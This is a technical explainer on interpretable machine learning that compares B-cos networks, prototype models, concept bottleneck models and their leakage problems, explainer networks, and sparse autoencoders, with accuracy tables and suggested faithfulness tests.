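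Böhle and colleagues rebuilt four standard networks and trained them from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Network | Ordinary | B-cos | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% | 0.98 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% | 1.06 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 1.04 |
| Inception v3 | 77.3% | 75.4% | 1.08 |

With longer training, the B-cos DenseNet-121 reached 74.4% accuracy, matching the ordinary DenseNet-121. The extra calculations make training and inference take up to 60% longer.

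The follow-up, *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), covers many more networks and finds a wider range of accuracy losses. ConvNext-Tiny, a newer convolutional design, lost 5.0 points. The smallest vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and combines information across them, lost 10.3. For the largest transformers, the difference was less than a point. Much of the loss in the convolutional networks seems to come from removing the biases. The B-cos ResNet-50 was 0.2 points behind the ordinary ResNet-50 but 2.4 points ahead of an ordinary ResNet-50 without biases.

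To test the explanations, the researchers tiled nine photographs of different classes into a 3 × 3 grid and computed the contributions to one class. The score is the share of positive contributions that falls on the photograph of that class. A map spread evenly over the grid would score 11%. B-cos DenseNet-121 scored 92.1%. Integrated gradients scored about 51% on the same network and 23% on the ordinary DenseNet-121.

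This test scores a map on where it locates the evidence, so an accurate map can fail. If the network uses part of the neighbouring photograph of a cat as evidence for "dog", an accurate map will show that and score lower.

Even without biases, the map does not fully match what the network has learned. The 2023 paper found that a network can recreate a kind of bias from any feature present in every image, such as the edge of the picture. The contributions still add up to the score, but some fall on the border and give the viewer no information about the object. Vision transformers also add a code for each patch's position, and the pixel contributions leave out whatever that code adds to the score.

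### Converting a trained network

Training from scratch takes a lot of compute and wastes the work already put into existing networks. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, start from a trained network instead. They rewrite its input layer to accept each colour value together with its reversed version. They give the original value half its old weight and the reversed value the negative of that half, which leaves every output unchanged. They keep the ReLUs but set B to 2 and delete all the biases, then fine-tune the network to recover the accuracy lost through those two changes.

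| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Error ratio, converted to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 0.94 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, original weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50, improved weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% | 1.19 |
| Smallest vision transformer | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 1.03 |
| Largest transformer with convolutional first layers | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | 1.04 |

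Across twelve networks, conversion beat training from scratch by 2.5 points on average. Ten of the converted networks reached the accuracy of the versions trained from scratch, 5.2 times faster on average. That speedup excludes the other two, which never reached that accuracy.

Five of the converted networks also beat the ordinary networks they came from. Some of that gain may come from extra training that the ordinary networks did not receive. The two versions of ResNet-50 show how much training matters. The improved weights, trained for longer on more varied images, score 4.8 points higher. Converting that stronger network loses 3.6 points, and that row is the most relevant for someone who already has a well-trained network.

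In a separate test on ResNet-18 with B set to 2, removing the biases raised the converted network's score on the grid test from 47.2% to 87.6%. Accuracy was no worse (71.5% without the biases, 71.2% with them).

### Prototypes on large pretrained networks

Conversion alters every layer of the trained network. Many recent prototype methods instead freeze the network, usually DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, and train only a small part on top. In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) train about a million parameters this way to build ProtoFM, which scores each class with a weighted sum of prototype scores, with no negative weights. They tested it on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with exactly labelled parts, which avoids the unnatural images that occlusion produces. ProtoFM's accuracy was competitive, and it did better than earlier prototype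 networks on a range of interpretability measures.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) described matching the accuracy of ordinary networks as an unsolved problem. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) has since come very close. Its method learns 1,024 concepts without class labels and assigns every patch of an image to exactly one of them, using at most 16 per image. It also adds a code for how each concept looks in that image, such as the type of wheel. On ImageNet it reached 83.2% accuracy, against 83.4% for the frozen DINOv2 network without the concepts. On four collections of birds, cars, dogs and flowers, the two differed by at most 2.2 points.

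DisParQ gives up some readability for its high accuracy. ProtoPNet adds up its matches directly, but in DisParQ a small transformer combines the concepts before a classifier uses the result, so there is no simple list of scores linking "wheel" to "car". The appearance codes may also carry much of the information. If the code for a wheel is detailed enough to identify the model of car, the word "wheel" describes only a small part of what the network uses.

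Baselines need checking here too. *DINO-QPM* (2026) builds another interpretable classifier on a frozen DINOv2 and compares it with a single linear layer trained on the same frozen features. That layer was less accurate than DINOv2's developers had reported, so the comparison may understate how much accuracy is lost by making the classifier interpretable.

### Scores on the five criteria

| Criterion | ProtoPNet | B-cos network |
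|---|---|---|
| Disentangling | A separate score for each prototype, though many prototypes overlap | None required; each class or unit gets its own map |
| Semantic explanation | Example patches without names | A coloured picture of the evidence without names |
| Restrictions | New layers and three-stage training, with class labels only | New calculation in almost every layer and no biases; conversion is possible |
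| Accuracy | From 2.9 points better to 3.5 worse on birds | From 0.6 points better to 10.3 worse on ImageNet, trained from scratch |
| Faithfulness | Exact from similarities to class score | Exact division of the score among pixels in networks without biases |

In both designs, a person has to label what the network learns, as with an interpretable filter. The two designs also need different tests of faithfulness. For a prototype network, the useful test is to change the image outside the matched rectangle and check whether the similarity changes. For a B-cos network, the useful test is to replace a region with natural-looking content and compare the resulting change in the score with the change predicted from the contribution map.

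## Using a concept bottleneck

In a concept bottleneck model, people name the concepts before training, whereas with a prototype or B-cos network they have to work out afterwards what each part means. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an old design in which a network predicts a list of named concepts from an image and then predicts the label from that list alone. To grade arthritis in knee X-rays, for example, the network first estimates features that radiologists already assess, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

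A concept bottleneck model computes its prediction as f(g(x)). The concept predictor g turns the image x into one value per concept, and the label predictor f turns those values into a label. A builder can give most networks this form by resizing one layer to one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept.

### One prediction and one correction

Here is an invented model that grades a knee from 0 (healthy) to 3 (severe), using three concepts on the same scale:

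severity = 0.1 + 0.8 × narrowing + 0.5 × spurs + 0.2 × calcification.

Suppose g predicts narrowing 2, spurs 2 and calcification 0 from an X-ray. The severity is 0.1 + 1.6 + 1.0 + 0 = 2.7, which rounds to grade 3 (severe). A radiologist looks at the X-ray, decides that the "spurs" are a flaw in the image and sets their value to 0. The severity falls to 1.7, which rounds to grade 2 (moderate).

In the real knee model, f is a small three-layer network, so a concept has no single weight. The user has to change the concept's value and rerun f to see its effect. This shows how the model's answer depends on the value it predicted for that concept, but not what causes the disease. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which could be a useful sign of arthritis even if reducing it did not help the joint.

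### Two losses and three ways of training

The concept loss measures how far the concept values are from the labels that people provided. The task loss measures the error in the final prediction. Independent training fits g to the concept loss and, separately, fits f to the task loss using the true concept values. Sequential training fits g first and then trains f on g's predictions. Joint training fits both at once:

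loss = task loss + λ × concept loss.

A small λ lets g distort the concepts when that helps the final prediction.

Koh and colleagues tested all three on knee X-rays, with 10 concepts, and on the CUB bird photographs, with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The knee column gives the root mean square error on the 0-to-3 scale.

| Training | Error on birds | Cost in points | Error ratio | Error on knees |
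|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no concept loss | 17.5% | | | 0.441 |
| Independent | 24.0% | 6.5 | 1.37 | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 6.8 | 1.39 | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 2.4 | 1.14 | 0.418 |

The networks in each pair are well matched because the standard one has the same narrow layer. Removing that layer changed its bird error only to 17.3%, so the bottleneck model's extra error comes from tying the layer to the concepts. Another network learned to predict the concepts as a side task but didn't have to base its answer on them, and it had the lowest bird error, 16.2%. Learning the concepts therefore improved accuracy on these photographs when the network wasn't restricted to them.

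Restricting a model to concepts can reduce its error when test images differ from training images. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network's error was 62.7%, and the joint bottleneck model's was 48.2%. Many species share each concept, so each concept appears against many backgrounds during training, and the model is less likely to confuse it with any one of them.

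### How much corrections help

Correcting two concepts on each knee X-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best because its label predictor, f, was trained on true concept values. In the sequential and joint models, f was trained on g's predictions, so a true value can be an unfamiliar input. A joint knee model with λ set to only 0.01 got slightly worse when Koh and colleagues replaced its predicted concept values with the true ones.

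Those experiments took every correction from the dataset's labels. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) simulated less reliable experts, using pictures of invented robots whose body parts determine which of two types they are by a known rule. An ordinary network reached 88% accuracy. A plain concept bottleneck started at 84.5% and reached 92.0% when a perfect expert corrected every concept on the robots the model was uncertain about. An expert who was right 80% of the time raised accuracy to 88.6% by correcting at most one concept per robot, but only to 86.0% by correcting them all.

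When a language model that was also right about 80% of the time made the corrections, accuracy fell to 83.6%. Its errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. A corrector's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to who should make the corrections.

The same benchmark includes a task in which models check handwritten Sudoku boards and pass uncertain ones to a person. With a target of 99% accuracy on the boards each model kept, the concept bottleneck handled 79.8% of all boards and an ordinary network handled 2.6%. The bottleneck had an advantage in this comparison because its concept detectors already group the digits by row, column and block.

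### The price in labels

The knee dataset needed ten concept labels for each of 36,369 data points, or about 364,000 in all. A bottleneck can offset some of this labeling work by reducing the number of training examples needed. The sequential knee model matched the standard network with about a quarter of the training data.

For CUB, online workers answered 312 questions about each of 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million answers in total. Koh and colleagues found these answers noisy and took a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species has the same 112 values. That leaves only 22,400 values (200 species × 112), few enough for someone to fill in from a field guide. However, the labels now describe the species and may be wrong for the bird in the picture, which matters for the accuracy figures below.

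Label-free models, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023, need no human concept labels. A language model lists concepts for each class, such as "striped fur" for a tiger. CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, then scores how well each concept fits each training image. A linear layer on top of a frozen image network learns to reproduce these scores, and a second linear layer turns its outputs into class scores.

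The post-hoc concept bottleneck, which Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou proposed in 2022, converts a trained network into a concept bottleneck model. The builder freezes the network and finds a direction in its activations for each concept, using a separate set of labelled images or the concept's text representation in a model like CLIP. A concept's score measures how far an image's activations lie along its direction. A new linear classifier then predicts the class from the scores.

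### Random concepts can work almost as well

High accuracy after such a conversion is weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues replaced the concept directions with random ones in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, models with meaningful concepts were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random concepts.

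Suppose, for example, that a network has two activations, a and b, and the random "concepts" are 2a + b and a − b. Adding them gives 3a, and subtracting twice the second from the first gives 3b. A linear classifier can therefore recover both activations, whatever the concepts are called.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) got more than 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes with strings of random letters as concepts, and again with terms from Roman law. They trace the high accuracy with irrelevant concepts to the two linear layers, which multiply into a single one, and they add a ReLU step inside the concept predictor to prevent this. The added step doesn't show whether the concept names are right, because a nonlinear layer can still carry information unrelated to a concept's name, and a linear layer can measure a concept correctly.

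Schmalwasser and colleagues ran a more direct test. They used images of coloured and patterned shapes in 36 classes, where they knew the rule that maps true concepts to classes, and replaced the learned classifier with that rule. If each concept score measures the concept it is named after, accuracy should not fall much.

| Source of the concept labels | Learned classifier | True rule |
|---|---|---|
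| Images from the task itself | 100% | 100% |
| Visually different images | 100% | 21% |
| Task images with 25% of labels flipped at random | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP scores | 99% | 54% |
| An automatic object detector | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would score about 3%. The detector's developers trained it on natural photographs, so plain shapes on a white background were hard for it. The row with random errors shows that even many mistakes can do little harm if they are unrelated to the image. Consistent mistakes, such as marking "boat" whenever there is water, cause the model to learn a different concept.

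A builder who takes concept examples from another dataset can check whether the concepts are likely to transfer poorly by training a simple classifier to tell those examples from the task images using their activations. This doesn't require labelling any task images. In these experiments, the easier the two sets were to tell apart, the worse the concepts transferred, with a correlation above 0.9.

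### What a residual path does to the explanation

A bottleneck loses accuracy when the list of concepts leaves out something the label depends on. The post-hoc design can restore accuracy with a residual path, which carries information from the activations to the class score without going through the concepts:

class score = concept part + residual part.

Suppose the concepts give species A a score of 2.0 and species B a score of 2.6, while the residual adds 1.5 to A and 0.1 to B. The network answers A, by 3.5 to 2.7. A user who sees only the concepts is shown evidence that favours B as the explanation for A. If the user then adds a crest that the network missed, and this raises B by 0.5, the answer is still A, by 3.5 to 3.2. Koh and colleagues warned about this, because the residual may contain its own evidence about the crest, which the correction does not change.

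Measuring the concepts' share of the score, in the same way as Steerling-8B's coverage, would not reveal the reversal. Removing the residual and counting how many predictions change is more useful. Instead of using a residual path, Tapli and colleagues train the final layer to imitate the class scores of an unrestricted classifier on the same frozen network. This narrows the accuracy gap while keeping every input to that layer a named concept.

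Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, widen the bottleneck instead. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the predicted probability p:

vector passed on = p × present vector + (1 − p) × absent vector.

Correcting a concept sets its probability, p, to 1 or 0. If each of 112 concepts had a vector of 16 numbers, the size that Skirzyński and colleagues used, the label predictor would receive 1,792 numbers. The user sees only the 112 probabilities.

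### How leakage works and how to measure it

Even a single number per concept can carry information beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose two equally common species both have red wings, and the network gives "red wing" a value of 0.91 for every bird of species A and 0.97 for every bird of species B. Both values mean yes, but the label predictor can use the difference to identify the species. When a user confirms the concept by setting it to 1, that difference is lost.

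Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives definitions in terms of mutual information, I. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the network's representation of it and Y the label. Then

concept-task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), for another concept j.

In the example, the true concept is the same for both species, so it provides 0 bits of information about the species. The predicted value identifies the species exactly, which is 1 bit, so the concept-task leakage is 1 bit. If the predicted value for "red wing" also revealed whether the beak was curved, beyond what red wings imply, that would be inter-concept leakage.

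Skirzyński and colleagues measured both kinds on the robots. Their inter-concept score differs slightly from the definition above because it compares two predicted concepts. The probabilistic model in the table represents concepts as uncertain quantities, and the energy-based model learns concept detection and label prediction together.

| Model | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
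| Plain concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The scores come from a single training run of each model. The energy-based model has the lowest scores and appears almost free of leakage because, until someone makes a correction, it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. It therefore has the weakest bottleneck of the models in the table.

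Another experiment tested whether the models used the extra information. Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" each model with its own answers, rounded to yes or no. This leaves every yes-or-no answer the same, so any fall in accuracy comes from losing the extra information in the original outputs or from switching to a different way of predicting. On the robots selected for correction, the concept embedding model lost 18.0 points of accuracy, the probabilistic model 17.7 and the energy-based model 6.0. The plain model, whose label predictor had learned from true yes-or-no values, lost nothing despite its leakage score of 0.0523.

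Label-free models performed worse after their concepts were corrected to the true values. In a single run on 25 bird species, correcting all concepts raised a model trained on human concept labels from 39.6% to 70.6% but lowered a label-free model from 84.8% to 44.5%. Over several runs on a set of skin lesions, correcting up to two concepts raised the model trained on clinicians' labels from 69.0% to 73.6% and lowered the label-free model from 69.7% to 60.0%.

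One remedy is to penalise the extra information during training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a component that tries to predict each internal representation from its concept alone. The network would be penalised for the difference between 0.91 and 0.97, because that difference can't be predicted from "red wing: yes".

### Where accuracy on the bird photographs comes from

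CUB is the standard test for these models, so it matters whether their accuracy there comes from the concepts. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) gave classifiers the annotators' concept labels for each photograph. The best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept models have reported accuracies above 70%. A model relying on the concepts could still exceed 37.5%, because a single worker labelled each photograph and a network may pick up finer differences than yes-or-no labels express.

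The majority-vote labels explain part of the gap. They agree with the annotators' labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, yet networks match the majority-vote labels about 95% of the time. A network can do this most easily by recognising the species and producing its typical concepts, including leg colour when the legs are out of view. The majority-vote labels also make the bird corrections in Koh and colleagues' experiments look better than they would in practice, because the "true" values came from the species, even though only visible parts were corrected.

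Saralajew and colleagues then tested how well a simple classifier could predict the species from the concept scores that a user sees.

| Training labels | Model | Model's own accuracy | From visible scores | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per species | Plain, joint training | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 |
| Per species | Concept embeddings | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 |
| Per photograph | Plain, joint training | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 |
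| Per photograph | Concept embeddings | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 |

When labels are assigned per species, concept embeddings are 4.3 points more accurate than the plain model, but they lose almost all of that advantage when they have to predict from the visible scores alone. When labels are assigned per photograph, their visible scores are less informative than the plain model's.

The scores also contain information about the species from outside the relevant part of the bird. A simple classifier recovered the species from the scores 72% of the time when each concept detector could use the whole image, 43% when each could use only a patch 33 pixels wide, and 16% when the patch was 9 pixels wide. Some of this drop occurred because smaller patches made concept detection less accurate, with accuracy falling from 96% to 90% and then 76%. Changing the patch size also meant changing the network, so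 the comparison does not isolate the effect of patch size exactly.

Even with small patches, a detector could respond to the wrong part of the image. In a network trained on labels per species, detectors for body, wing and tail concepts often responded to the head, which is a good clue to the species. When the researchers blurred the part that a concept describes, the concept embedding model's score for that concept fell by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. A user reading the concept scores would have little sign of what had changed.

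### The case for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because concept lists are rarely complete. In one version of the robot task, the list covered only six of the ten types of foot, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four. A user cannot correct a concept that isn't on the list, and correcting every listed concept on the uncertain robots raised the plain model from 77.6% to 85.7%, still below the ordinary network's 88%.

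On this view, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the residual information R to supply whatever the image X says about the label beyond the concepts:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

Localisation requires the useful information about each concept to be in the component that a correction changes. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the error in the final prediction when every concept is set to its true value.

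The evidence comes from a CUB task with only 22 concepts. An independent bottleneck reached 47.6% accuracy, while a hybrid model with 500 unnamed units beside the 22 concepts and the added loss reached 73.3%. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, and corrections improved the hybrid too. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. The bottleneck and the hybrid shared 4.3 of the five on average. Two independent bottlenecks trained from different seeds shared 4.5, and the bottleneck shared 2.0 with a hybrid trained without the added loss.

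This shows that leakage need not ruin corrections. It is weaker evidence about explanations, because 500 small weights can together outweigh the five largest. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete explanation is still useful, and that a bottleneck without leakage would explain no more while being much less accurate. This argument is persuasive if the user knows the explanation is incomplete.

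### When a correct correction makes the answer worse

People rarely check every concept, and correcting only some of them can make the prediction worse even without leakage. In the invented knee model, if the true values are narrowing 1, spurs 3 and calcification 0, the severity is 2.4, or grade 2. If the network predicts 2 for narrowing and 1 for spurs, the errors nearly cancel and the severity is 2.2, still grade 2. A radiologist who corrects only the narrowing lowers the severity to 1.4, which is grade 1, and has to correct the spurs as well to get back to grade 2.

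*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in models with residual paths, a correction can increase the average loss by any chosen amount even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely. The two conditions describe where information is stored, but they don't control how the label predictor responds when a correction changes a concept and leaves the residual unchanged. Training may never have produced that combination of concept and residual.

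On CUB, Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 different lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting every concept reduced the average error, as intended. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss at some point rose above its level with no corrections, counting even tiny increases. The largest increase averaged 0.0054, about a quarter of the 0.0198 increase that full correction caused in models without the added loss.

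They then added another term to training, which penalises any single correction that raises the loss:

penalty = max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it).

This cut the average worst increase to 0.0004 and the share of orders with a harmful point to 51.4%. Accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 77.9% for models with neither addition. Harm was also more common when the concept list left out more of what determines the species.

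### Telling harmful leakage from harmless

A leakage score alone is not enough to answer this question, as the energy-based model shows. The following tests measure what a user would experience, and most need only a held-out set of images with reliable concept labels.

| Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Give the model its own concept answers back, rounded to yes or no | Accuracy falls |
| Predict the label from the visible concept scores alone | Accuracy is well below the model's own |
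| Correct a few concepts at a time, in the order that users would | The average loss rises along the way |
| Blur the part of the image that a concept describes, then an unrelated part | The concept's score barely moves, or moves equally for both |
| Replace the concepts with the same number of random ones | Accuracy barely changes |

The last test checks only whether accuracy is evidence that the concepts are good, and a model that fails it may still have good concepts. The corrections in the third test should include the kinds of mistakes real users make, mostly on concepts they find hard to see. The results should also be compared with an ordinary network's accuracy. If a model gains eight points from corrections but is still less accurate than an ordinary network that needed none, it has little value as a decision aid.

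How much a failure matters depends on what the model is for. If radiologists use the concepts only to correct mistakes, a residual path is acceptable as long as partial corrections reliably help. If someone must give a patient the full reasons for a decision, the path is a defect even when every correction works. The explanation should then at least state how often removing the path changes the model's answer.

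A large gap between the model and its visible scores can also be a sign of a missing concept. In the robot task, replacing the six specific foot types with one concept that covered all ten, "pointy or flat", raised the plain model's accuracy after full correction from 85.7% to 92.0% without relying on leakage.

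## Attaching a second network to a trained one

A concept bottleneck changes how a network reaches its answers, even when the builder starts from a trained one. A builder who can't accept this change can leave the network as it is and train a second network to rewrite its activations in a clearer form. For image classifiers, the second network can be the explainer that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2018. For language models, it is usually a sparse autoencoder. The original network keeps its accuracy, but the rewritten activations never quite match the original ones.

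### Inside the explainer

The explainer takes in feature maps from a high layer of the trained classifier, the performer, and passes them along two tracks. The interpretable track has two convolutional layers, each with the mask that interpretable CNNs use to delete activity far from a filter's peak. The ordinary track has one convolutional layer and no mask, and it carries textures and anything else that doesn't fit into one compact patch. The explainer then adds the results:

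combined map = p × interpretable map + (1 − p) × ordinary map.

Training sets p, a single number between 0 and 1 for the whole explainer. Before adding the two tracks, the explainer divides each channel by its average activation, so that neither track dominates just because its values are larger. If a channel then has the value 2 on the interpretable track and 1 on the ordinary track, and p is 0.9, the combined value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9.

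A decoder with two fully connected layers turns the combined maps into a copy of the activations in two of the performer's upper layers. To measure how much information the explainer lost, Zhang and colleagues fed this copy back into the performer and compared the resulting error rate with the performer's own.

The training loss has three parts:

loss = reconstruction error − η log p + filter loss.

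The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the copied activations and the real ones. The middle term favors a large p, since −log p falls from 0.69 at p = 0.5 to 0.04 at p = 0.96. The filter loss comes from the interpretable CNN and is lower when a filter has a single peak. None of the three terms needs labels for object parts.

In VGG-16, the explainer takes its input from just below the top convolutional layer and rebuilds the activations above it, bypassing the performer's own top filters. It reaches nearly the same activations through object parts, a route the performer does not take. The explainer therefore fails the nativeness condition for faithfulness, and its value depends on how closely its activations match the performer's.

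### Clearer filters, worse copies

The explainer scored best on interpretability with the CUB bird photographs, where each performer only had to distinguish birds from other images. Lower location instability is better. The error ratio is the error from the rebuilt features divided by the performer's own error.

| Performer | Instability, performer | Instability, explainer | p | Error, performer | Error, rebuilt features | Error ratio |
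|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.150 | 0.091 | 0.58 | 4.41% | 10.98% | 2.5 |
| VGG-M | 0.148 | 0.082 | 0.86 | 2.66% | 6.84% | 2.6 |
| VGG-S | 0.148 | 0.070 | 0.95 | 2.76% | 8.53% | 3.1 |
| VGG-16 | 0.137 | 0.049 | 0.96 | 1.09% | 6.04% | 5.5 |

VGG-16's instability fell by almost two thirds, from 0.1373 to 0.0490, but the rebuilt features led to 5.5 times as many mistakes. Zhang and colleagues put these error rates in an appendix. Their main text gives error rates only for the six-animal task, where the error ratios are much lower, at 1.07 for VGG-16 and 1.17 for VGG-S. VGG-16's instability also fell much less on that task, from 0.128 to 0.109. The trade-off was better for VGG-M, whose instability fell from 0.135 to 0.097 while its error rose only from 6.12% to 6.62%.

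Some of the gain in stability probably comes from the masks. On the tasks that separate one animal from everything else, the explainers' instability was between 0.090 and 0.097. In the later experiments on interpretable CNNs, adding a mask without the filter loss lowered the instability of similar networks to between 0.089 and 0.094. Zhang and colleagues do not report an explainer with masks but no filter loss, so the loss's separate contribution to the explainers' stability is unknown.

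### Why p is not a neutral measure

Zhang and colleagues read the p of 0.958 for VGG-16 on birds as meaning that object parts represent about 96% of the performer's feature information. That reading is hard to defend because the −log p term encourages a large p. They acknowledge that applying the filter loss to a blend of the two tracks does too. Only the reconstruction error limits how large p becomes.

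The push was weaker for VGG-16, where η was 150,000, than for the other networks, where it was 1,000,000. AlexNet had the lowest p on birds despite its larger η, so its features are probably harder to rebuild from compact patches. But the size of the gap, 0.58 against 0.96, has no clear meaning.

Even without those pressures, p would measure a signal's size, not its importance. Suppose two kinds of animal have identical shapes and differ only in their coats. The interpretable track gives the same output for both, so the choice between them depends entirely on the ordinary track, even if that track supplies only 4% of the signal.

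The paper prints the p values for the animal tasks twice, with the columns in a different order. The appendix lists VGG-M's p as 0.81 for separating one animal from everything else and 0.90 for telling six animals apart, while the main table swaps the two values. The main table must be wrong, because it lists a six-animal value for AlexNet, which Zhang and colleagues never trained on that task.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the reconstruction error with an ordinary classification loss. The VGG-16 version then had an error rate of only 0.90% on birds, lower than the performer's. The explainer's structure can therefore support accurate classification, but this version had learned to recognise birds for itself, so Zhang and colleagues rightly do not count it as an explanation of the performer. A second network can be accurate and have clear filters without explaining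 the first.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most language models are transformers, which keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention layers add information from other tokens to this list. MLP layers, which contain the neurons, process each token separately and add their results to the same list.

A sparse autoencoder attaches to one point in the model and rewrites the numbers there as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries of 73,728 directions for a model with 2,304 numbers per token, and about 80 to 320 directions were active at a time.

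The encoder decides how strongly each dictionary entry is active, and the decoder adds up the directions:

z = ReLU(encoder weights × x + constants)

x̂ = sum of each zⱼ × direction j + constants.

Here x is the original list of activations, z the list of entry strengths and x̂ the reconstruction. Training lowers

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the zⱼ).

The second term keeps most entries at zero. Without it, the autoencoder could spread every activation over thousands of entries, and nobody could interpret the result.

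The earlier example of three features sharing two neurons shows the steps. The dictionary holds three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions and has no constants. If the neurons' activations are (1.9, 0.1), the dot products are 1.9, −0.86 and −1.04. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, leaving one active entry of 1.9. The reconstruction is (1.9, 0), and the residual is (0, 0.1). With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.01 + 0.19 = 0.20.

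This penalty also makes the learned strengths slightly too small. Reducing the entry's strength to 1.85 adds 0.0025 to the squared error but takes 0.005 off the penalty, so the total loss falls. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so one token can use more entries than another. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry.

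### What the reconstruction leaves out

To see whether the residual matters, a researcher replaces the model's activations with the reconstruction, runs the remaining layers and measures how much worse the model predicts text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compare this damage with the damage from replacing the activations with zeros:

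share of damage = (loss with reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss).

Suppose the normal loss is 3.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.2 and the loss with zeros is 9.0. The reconstruction adds 0.2 to the loss and zeros add 6.0, so the reconstruction causes about 3% of the increase that zeros cause. Researchers would typically report that the autoencoder recovers 97% of the loss. That percentage is so high because zeroing a layer is so destructive. An increase of 0.2 still means that the model gives the correct next token about 18% less probability on average, so it is better to report the raw increase as well.

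The increase in loss also shows that the model was using something in the residual, but a list of active entries does not reveal what it was.

### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a small one-layer model. Its median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, according to Cammarata, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The entries in the autoencoder's dictionary looked much clearer, and some responded to DNA sequences or legal terminology.

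In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model used in real applications. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) describes features for immunology, coding errors and the Golden Gate Bridge, and others associated with deception, racism and making bombs. The researchers also changed the model's behaviour by boosting a feature. For 24 hours the public could talk to a version with the bridge feature added to its representation of every word, and it brought up the bridge whatever the question was.

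This experiment goes further than showing examples of text that activate an entry, because it boosts the entry and shows the effect. It is weaker evidence about how Claude normally works, because adding the same strong signal at every word puts the model in a state that ordinary text probably never produces, which is the risk described in the validity condition. It also provides little evidence about the thousands of entries that nobody boosted.

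### Recovering features that the researcher planted

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from features they chose. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

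When all the features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance in the data but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features (cosine similarity above 0.8). TopK, the fourth type, recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every data point leaves less room for alternative solutions.

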